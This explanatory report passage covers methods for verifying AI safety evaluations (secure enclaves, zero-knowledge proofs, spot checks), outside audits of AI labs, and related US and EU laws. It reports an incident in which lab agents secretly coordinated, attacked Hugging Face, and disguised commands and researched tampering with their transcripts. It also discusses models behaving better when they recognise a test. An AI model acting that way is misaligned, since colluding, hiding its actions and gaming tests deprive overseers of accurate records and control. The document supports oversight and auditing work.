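Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPUs, the chips that normally run language models, so the researchers had to use ordinary processors and compress the model's weights.

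| Hardware | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, full-precision model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the audit cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on a GPU. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's summary is the ratio for the ordinary processor. A test with 12,000 prompts and 500 tokens for each would cost about $350 in the enclave and $7 on the GPU. That price might be acceptable for an occasional audit, but a single enclave would need 38 days to finish, compared with about eight hours for the GPU. Serving every customer this way would not be feasible.

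Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to as little as five times with GPUs that have a secure mode. Such chips already existed in 2025, but the researchers noted that an enclave could not yet span several of them, as the largest models require. For these models, they propose that an enclave compress the weights and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the full one. The company could then audit the compressed version and deploy the full one. But the signature would prove only where the compressed version came from. In the researchers' test, the two versions' scores differed by more than seven points, so an audit of one is imperfect evidence about the other.

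Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, in this case Amazon, whose key signs the statements. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack secure hardware. A developer could run the audit on several manufacturers' chips and let people choose which signature to trust, but then a flaw in any one of those chips could leak the weights and the test questions.

An attestation also covers only what is inside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues tested only a model, but a commercial safety system also includes a system prompt, classifiers and thresholds. A company could keep the audited weights and raise the blocking threshold until the filter blocked almost nothing, and the hash of the weights would still match. The attestation would have to cover all of these parts to support a claim about the whole system.

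### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Kroll and colleagues retell a classic example in which two millionaires use such a proof to find out who is richer, and so who should pay for lunch, without either disclosing their wealth. South and colleagues used zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check, to prove test results for models with secret weights. The method relies on mathematics rather than a chip manufacturer's signature.

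Software translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that a correct calculation must satisfy. It then creates a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The developer runs the model on the test questions and generates a proof for each answer. Each proof shows that weights with a certain hash produced that answer to that question, without revealing the weights. Anyone with the verification key can check the proofs and add up the score.

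This proves that the developer has a model with the claimed score. To check whether the developer also serves that model, a customer can pick an answer they received and challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. A developer that used a different model can't do this. The proof comes after the answer, so it doesn't slow down the product. Each challenge covers only one answer, but if customers challenge answers at random, a developer that often swaps models will probably get caught.

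The developer can also combine the proofs into one that reveals only the overall score. South and colleagues acknowledge that this would hide some flaws. For example, an outsider with the individual answers could discover that a face recognition system with good overall accuracy works much better for white and male faces, but could not learn this from the overall score.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. The table gives three of South and colleagues' results.

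| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check the proof | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

The time needed to produce a proof depends more on the number of calculations than on the number of parameters, which is why the language model took longer than the larger image generator. Proving a single token took 46 minutes. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine, although several machines could prove different tokens at the same time.

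Proofs have since become much faster. Jin and colleagues put the overhead of leading proof systems at up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is a third of nanoGPT's time for a model 52,000 times as large, though the figures come from different proof systems and probably different hardware. At 15 minutes per token, a 300-token answer would take 75 hours of computing, so proving every reply from a large chatbot remains impractical. A company could still prove an occasional short output when challenged, such as a filter's one-word decision to block a message.

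### Spot checks

Jin and colleagues proposed AFTUNE, a method that needs less computation and combines commitments with secure hardware. The provider trains or runs the model on ordinary GPUs at nearly full speed and later proves that it did a sample of the work honestly.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. AFTUNE groups these into blocks and records the values that pass from one block to the next. The provider stores the values and sends their hashes to the customer while the work is under way. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave loads each one, repeats its calculations and compares the results with the recorded values. The enclave holds only one block at a time, so the method also works for models too large to fit in it. The provider can't change the recorded values to pass the check, because it sent the hashes before it knew which blocks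 the customer would choose.

Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model took 11% to 28% longer with AFTUNE, depending on block size. For 2,048 training examples, the provider also had to store 179 to 304 GB of intermediate values. Checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes.

If a provider tampers with *k* blocks and the customer checks a share *π* of all blocks, the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − *π*)ᵏ. Large substitutions are therefore easier to catch than small ones. Jin and colleagues calculate that, for Llama 3.1 8B, checking 20% of blocks would give an 87% chance of detecting that the provider had replaced the whole model during one training step. With blocks half as large, the chance would be 98%. But an attacker who alters 10% of the parameters might need to tamper with only one block, and checking half of all blocks would then catch the change only half the time.

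Spot checks need far fewer requests than comparing answers statistically. Suppose again that a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. If the whole model is different, any block from a swapped request will reveal it, so checking one block from each of 29 random requests gives a 95% chance of catching the provider (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). The tester with the borderline question needed about 26,000 repetitions. The sample has to include ordinary customers' requests, because a provider that recognises the auditor's account could serve the genuine model to the auditor and the cheaper one to everyone else.

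Rounding weakens the method. Different chips give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the enclave has to accept small discrepancies. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, these discrepancies were large enough to hide deliberate changes to the values that determine a model's answer. They doubt that a provider could work out such changes while a customer waits, but still recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking answers. That would be expensive for services that use smaller formats to save memory.

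AFTUNE also relies on the enclave's manufacturer and takes the provider's published hash of the original model as its starting point. If the provider had hidden a backdoor in that model before hashing it, every check would still pass.

### Tests that the public can replay

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has argued for bringing this kind of checking to safety evaluations. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) starts from an invitation from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to help release the recommendation engine behind X's "For You" feed. Tang writes that publishing the weights alone could have helped fraudsters and would not have established which system the company had released.

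Tang sees the same gap when a lab publishes a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe enough to release, and invites outsiders to audit it. Even if the auditors' software is open source, the public can't confirm that they tested the system now in use or that the published transcript is complete.

Tang draws a comparison with reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. People can then compare hashes to confirm that a program came from its published code. Tang describes this as the norm even for proprietary operating systems, with a hash for each component. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a chatbot's model runs on the company's servers. Someone without the source code can't rebuild a closed operating system, but they can hash their own copy and check whether it matches everyone else's. A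 chatbot's customers have no copy to hash, so they would still need an attestation from the company's servers.

Tang also wants the public to be able to replay the tests. Two runs of the same test can differ even if nobody has tampered with them, because a model's choice of words is partly random. Kroll and colleagues propose that software that makes random decisions of any kind should take all its random choices from one recorded starting number, called a seed, so that anyone who uses the same seed gets the same choices. The company shouldn't pick the seed alone, since it could try thousands and keep the one with the best result. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining numbers from several sources, including one outside the organisation's control.

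The record of test runs also needs to be complete. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test on any one run. A company that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and it could publish the genuine transcript of that pass alone. To prevent this, the company could announce the number of runs in advance and commit to every transcript as each run finishes. Any gap in the series would then be visible, but runs the company had carried out secretly beforehand would not.

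### A valid proof of a poor test

All these methods can prove that a certain test ran on a certain system, but not that the test was good. South and colleagues say that a verified evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. Zhu and Chang's flawed hotel experiment could have run in an enclave and received a valid signature.

Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that software verification can prove that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification is lawful or sensible. Kim (2017) replied to them in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. A lender could prove that it applied the same rule to every applicant, and the rule could still disadvantage women.

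Proof that the tested and deployed systems are identical does not show that they behave the same way. Volkswagen designed its engine software to detect emissions tests and reduce emissions during them. The cars on the road ran the same software, so comparing hashes would have shown no difference. A language model that behaves better when it recognises a test would also pass a hash comparison.

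## Independent audits of confidential material

A company can prove which test it ran on which model, but someone still has to judge whether the test was any good and whether the company acts on the results. Much of the evidence, such as incident records and the conversations in which staff chose a threshold, is confidential. An independent auditor can read it under contract and publish a conclusion, much as an accountant reads a company's books and signs a statement for investors.

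Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot justify trust in the leading AI developers, because many safety and security details should stay confidential and most readers could not interpret them anyway. They also consider a company's own assurances insufficient, since self-checking has a poor record in other industries. They want private auditors to get deep access to non-public information, verify the company's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

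These audits would cover the whole company. An auditor who tested a safety classifier in isolation might find it accurate and never learn that employees use the same model without it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", meaning a conclusion about the whole drawn from examining one part.

Their argument assumes that an expert who sees the evidence will know what it means. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, doubts this for the gravest risks. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra supports a role for outside evaluators but considers much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Cotra argues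 that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

The objection is weaker for ordinary classifiers. Recall, the share of harmful items a classifier catches, has an agreed formula, so a finding that a classifier caught 900 of 1,000 harmful items depends little on the auditor's opinion, provided the items and labels were sound. Readers have to trust the auditor much more when the finding is that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer.

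*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work and influence if audits became routine. That is a reason to look closely at the terms on which such organisations now work, though it doesn't refute the paper's argument.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits can justify very different degrees of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor has access to more information and relies on fewer assumptions.

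| Level | What the auditor does | What remains on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The accuracy of that information, and whatever lies outside those systems | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and assesses risks across the company | Some of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
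| AAL-3 | Assesses the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | The absence of a well-organised deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rules out any deception large enough to matter | Mainly the auditor's own competence and honesty | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its filter catches 95% of requests for help with weapons. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the filter and accept the company's statement that every customer's request passes through it. At AAL-2, the auditor might also inspect deployment records and interview engineers. A company could still pass at AAL-2 by forging the records and coaching the engineers, but an auditor at AAL-4 would have to catch the forgery.

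Brundage and colleagues say that neither the technology nor the organisations exist for AAL-3 and AAL-4, and they call for research and early pilots. Part of the technical difficulty is that attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow or too restricted to cover everything a large AI company runs. Even perfect proofs would cover only the computers that the company offers for inspection, and an auditor trying to rule out deception would also have to account for any it had not mentioned.

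An audit can also go out of date within days. If an auditor had approved Grok's instructions on 6 July 2025, the approval would have covered a different system from the one that praised Hitler on 8 July. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when any of those conditions fails. Automated monitoring would track whatever changes quickly, such as API behaviour, while auditors would return periodically to examine what changes more slowly, such as governance.

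### From reviewing a method to investigating an incident

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them for misuse in biology and hacking to estimate how dangerous other people could make them. It asked outside experts, including METR, to review this method, and METR published a summary of its review in October. OpenAI chose the question and ran the experiments, and the reviewers commented on whether the approach was sound. Such a review can expose a weak test before anyone relies on it, but it can't confirm the results, because the reviewers depend on the company to run the experiments as described.

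OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. The gpt-oss review was better suited to finding blind spots.

OpenAI kept considerable control over what outside testers published. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model. Results from testing before release fell under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system cards. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model, but its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

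The investigation of the Hugging Face breach revealed more. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which tests how well they exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their account.

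The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents had done and why, within dates OpenAI set. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. The team could therefore explain much of the attack but could not tell other companies whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent another one. OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, which the team did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

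OpenAI and the investigators had planned two days on site. The visit grew to six days over three trips because the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the first set of data and then pointed out gaps in the second. OpenAI responded with a fuller collection of transcripts. The extra time corrected at least one misunderstanding that the investigators might otherwise have published. They had taken "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a project, and learned only on the third trip that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work.

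The team had far more material than it could read. To get through about 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, and there were also more than 70,000 messages and files. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It also warns that the data omitted a small share of the relevant activity.

The agents had researched ways to tamper with their own transcripts, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, they had disguised some of the commands they ran. All the tampering the team found was small in scale. Still, it creates a problem that accountants seldom face, because even a company that hands over its files honestly may give the auditor evidence that its own software has altered.

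OpenAI could redact anything in the Hugging Face report that was not already public. The private version contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The team could disclose the main terms of the agreement, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers could therefore see roughly where OpenAI had intervened, whereas readers of the GPT-5.6 Sol post knew only that OpenAI had approved it.

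### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

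Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

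METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of what auditors can find with deeper access. METR reports that in 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have tried this, because customers never interact with that system.

Access to private documents can also reveal how a company chose its words. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's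 leading indicators. The public statement was accurate if the estimate was right, but "about two" would have told readers more. Only someone with access to the private version could have pointed this out.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important matter, and Anthropic let it publish the disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

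METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it included a table of the important points it could and could not discuss.

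METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore lose more from the redactions than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly one way. When experts could reasonably disagree about evidence, other experts need to see it, as Cotra had argued six weeks earlier.

For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI models, METR received unredacted test data and an internal critique by Anthropic staff. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind its argument, but could not publish the answers. Readers therefore had to trust both Anthropic's answers and METR's reading of them.

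### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's promise with a similar one. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which interprets models' internal activity). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot was much more restrictive than promised.

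Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. The table compares the pilot's terms with those of three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Subject | Material | Time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
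| METR at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents and training, under Amodei's promise | Employee-like access | Ongoing | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

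**Apollo Research** will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that six Apollo staff will do the work. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

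The rule about conversations protects OpenAI from having a careless remark presented as fact. It also gives the company some control over warnings from its own engineers, who may know about undocumented problems. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing routinely.

**Transluce** will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish findings only about released models, which is a serious restriction. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and METR was able to discuss it. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, the full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce could not tell the public.

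Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why internal models matter. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An unreleased model can also do damage inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor's training.

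METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, including searches for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. This gives METR more freedom than the Hugging Face team had with its seven questions.

**Goodfire**'s work is closer to consulting than to an audit. It will analyse models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz likens the arrangement to contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

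### Who pays and who chooses

Companies pay their own financial auditors, who may fear losing the client after a harsh report. METR and Transluce avoid part of this problem by refusing payment from the companies they assess, but they still rely on those companies for resources. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, and Transluce will use devices, computing power and office space that OpenAI provides. Few nonprofits could easily pay for these themselves.

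Anthropic says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six people who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment meet the operational condition only loosely, although it is hard to see how anyone could examine such sensitive material elsewhere.

A company can influence evaluators more through access than through money, because it can decline to invite them back. In METR's Hugging Face report, the investigators acknowledged with unusual candour that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed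 if OpenAI had been required to let them in.

SE Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

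METR's published disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence against such a complete dismissal, but METR's authority is still revocable. Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding and accept the bad publicity, whereas a bank cannot remove its government supervisor. Both sides also considered the model low-risk, so this one disagreement is weak evidence of what would happen if METR's findings threatened a major release.

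Letting companies choose their auditors creates another danger even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others. If a company could consult five privately and publish only the most favourable report, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of receiving at least one that missed the flaw. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

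One proposal is to add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body could withdraw accreditation from an AI auditor whose work was careless or biased. No such body oversees METR, Transluce or Apollo, so for now readers have to judge them by their published work and by how much they disclose about the terms of their audits.

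### Permission to say what was withheld

Evaluators have focused much of their negotiating on the right to describe the constraints they work under. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Under Transluce's especially detailed terms, it can ask for more access during its six-week engagement, though OpenAI decides, and it will report each request, OpenAI's answer and the effect on its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly.

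Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One requirement is enough technical access to assess the specific characteristics being evaluated. Charnock and colleagues observe that the standard does not specify what kind of access each case requires. A company and an evaluator could therefore both cite AEF-1 while disagreeing about whether black-box access was sufficient.

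The time allowed for evaluation is similarly vague. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators might get less than a week or more than 20 working days before a model's release. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer periods allow evaluators to design new tests and repeat surprising results, but they also take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

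A shared format for reporting access, payment and redactions would still let readers compare audits of different companies and notice when a company had become more restrictive. The right to report a refusal gives the company a reason to agree to reasonable requests, because the public can draw its own conclusions from a refusal. But reporting a refusal does not supply the missing evidence. METR exercised this right fully in November, and its readers still could not examine most of the best evidence about how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

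### Uninvited outsiders and the case for a safe harbour

Hartmann and colleagues could test commercial filters without being invited by the companies. They chose their own questions, and no company could redact unflattering findings. But they often could not find out which model they had tested, and they could not have learned about an unreleased model or a company's handling of incidents by sending queries.

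Uninvited testers also risk losing their accounts. To measure how often a chatbot refuses, a tester might ask it a hundred times for help with a weapon. This looks much like the behavior of someone who wants the weapon, and a monitoring system may suspend both users. Terms of service can deter the research altogether, which is why Young left commercial filters out of the guardrail comparison.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbour, meaning a promise of protection for good-faith testing. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes the underlying study, in which the team reviewed the policies, access terms and enforcement practices of seven major AI companies. The proposal has two parts:

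- **A legal safe harbour** would commit the company not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find.
- **A technical safe harbour** would protect the same researchers from having their accounts suspended for the testing.

Both parts depend on who decides what counts as good faith. If the company decides, it can withdraw protection from research that embarrasses it. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent institutions, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Vetting makes it harder for an attacker to pose as a researcher, but it could exclude journalists or independent programmers who lack an institution's support.

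The protection would need limits. It might reasonably cover prompts like those described in OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Pathway, but not the use of stolen credentials, which OpenEvidence also alleged.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the measures that policymakers and developers should introduce. They want the protection to cover auditors as well as safety researchers, provided they follow established good practice. They also warn that excusing auditors from legal responsibility for harm caused by careless work could create a "liability gap".

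Researchers still can't count on such protection from every company, and Transluce's disclosure policy makes an exception for developers that don't offer it. An academic who wants to compare several companies' filters has to check each company's terms and may have to leave out any company that forbids the test.

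## What the law requires companies to show, and to whom

A company can decline a voluntary audit or end it early. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have limited that choice for the largest AI developers, and US federal agencies must now ask for certain documents when they buy a language model. None of these rules requires a company to publish its system prompts, thresholds or evaluation code. Companies give the more sensitive evidence to officials, who mostly keep it confidential.

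| Rule | What the public gets | What only officials get | Independent check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary, in some cases | A safety report that includes system prompts; serious incidents | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical incidents; risks from internal use | None | $1 million per violation |
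| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus details of ownership | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's AI safety law, from January 2027 | A framework, model reports and, later, an audit summary | Critical incidents and risk assessments | A yearly audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
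| US federal purchasing guidance | Nothing | Documents for the agency that is buying | None | Loss of the contract |

### Europe: system prompts for the regulator

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a legal category for the most powerful models. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies may comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so those that don't sign the code have not promised to hand over their prompts.

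A company that does sign must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Measure 7.1 of the code, the report must describe how the company wants the model to behave. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, this description includes the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. It also includes the system prompts for all of the company's own AI systems that use the model.

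The AI Office therefore receives prompts that companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept from the public. GovAI suggests that assessors look for missing prompts and compare the rest with any that outsiders have extracted. A mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove that the report was false, because extracted prompts can be unreliable.

The requirement has two gaps. It covers only the signatory's own products, not those that other businesses build on its models. Also, a report written before a model's release won't include later changes to the prompts until the company updates the report.

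Under the code, companies should also use outside evaluators, unless they have searched for qualified ones and found none, or their model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They have to publish a summary of the report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, requesting access to a model or ordering a recall. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access beyond the ordinary API, including to source code. METR and Apollo Research can only negotiate for such access, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses, up to €300 million if the company's turnover is €10 billion.

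### California and New York: catastrophic risks only

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A company that trains an equally capable model with fewer calculations could therefore stay outside the law. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

AGORA's online archive of AI laws includes the full text of SB 53 as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

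This definition excludes political bias, Grok's sexualised images and the low detection rate for abuse images of Black children. A company could keep its evidence on all three secret without breaking SB 53.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which can be part of a system card. The company chooses the tests, and the law doesn't require it to reveal the number of prompts, the grader's error rates or the thresholds. It must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were.

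Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Apollo Research and Transluce had to negotiate for a similar right when they agreed to work at OpenAI. Companies must also keep the unredacted version for five years so that investigators can request it later.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The law's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who noticed a secret change to a chatbot's prompt might have to rely on older laws.

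Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, but SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count even if no one is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR's investigators found that some of the agents had disguised their commands, so lawyers could argue either way about whether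 OpenAI had to report the attack.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and model reports the act requires as identical to California's. The wording differs slightly, since New York's act requires companies to describe their practices "in detail".

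The laws differ more in what officials can demand. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps demand error rates for filters that block requests about biological weapons. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the law.

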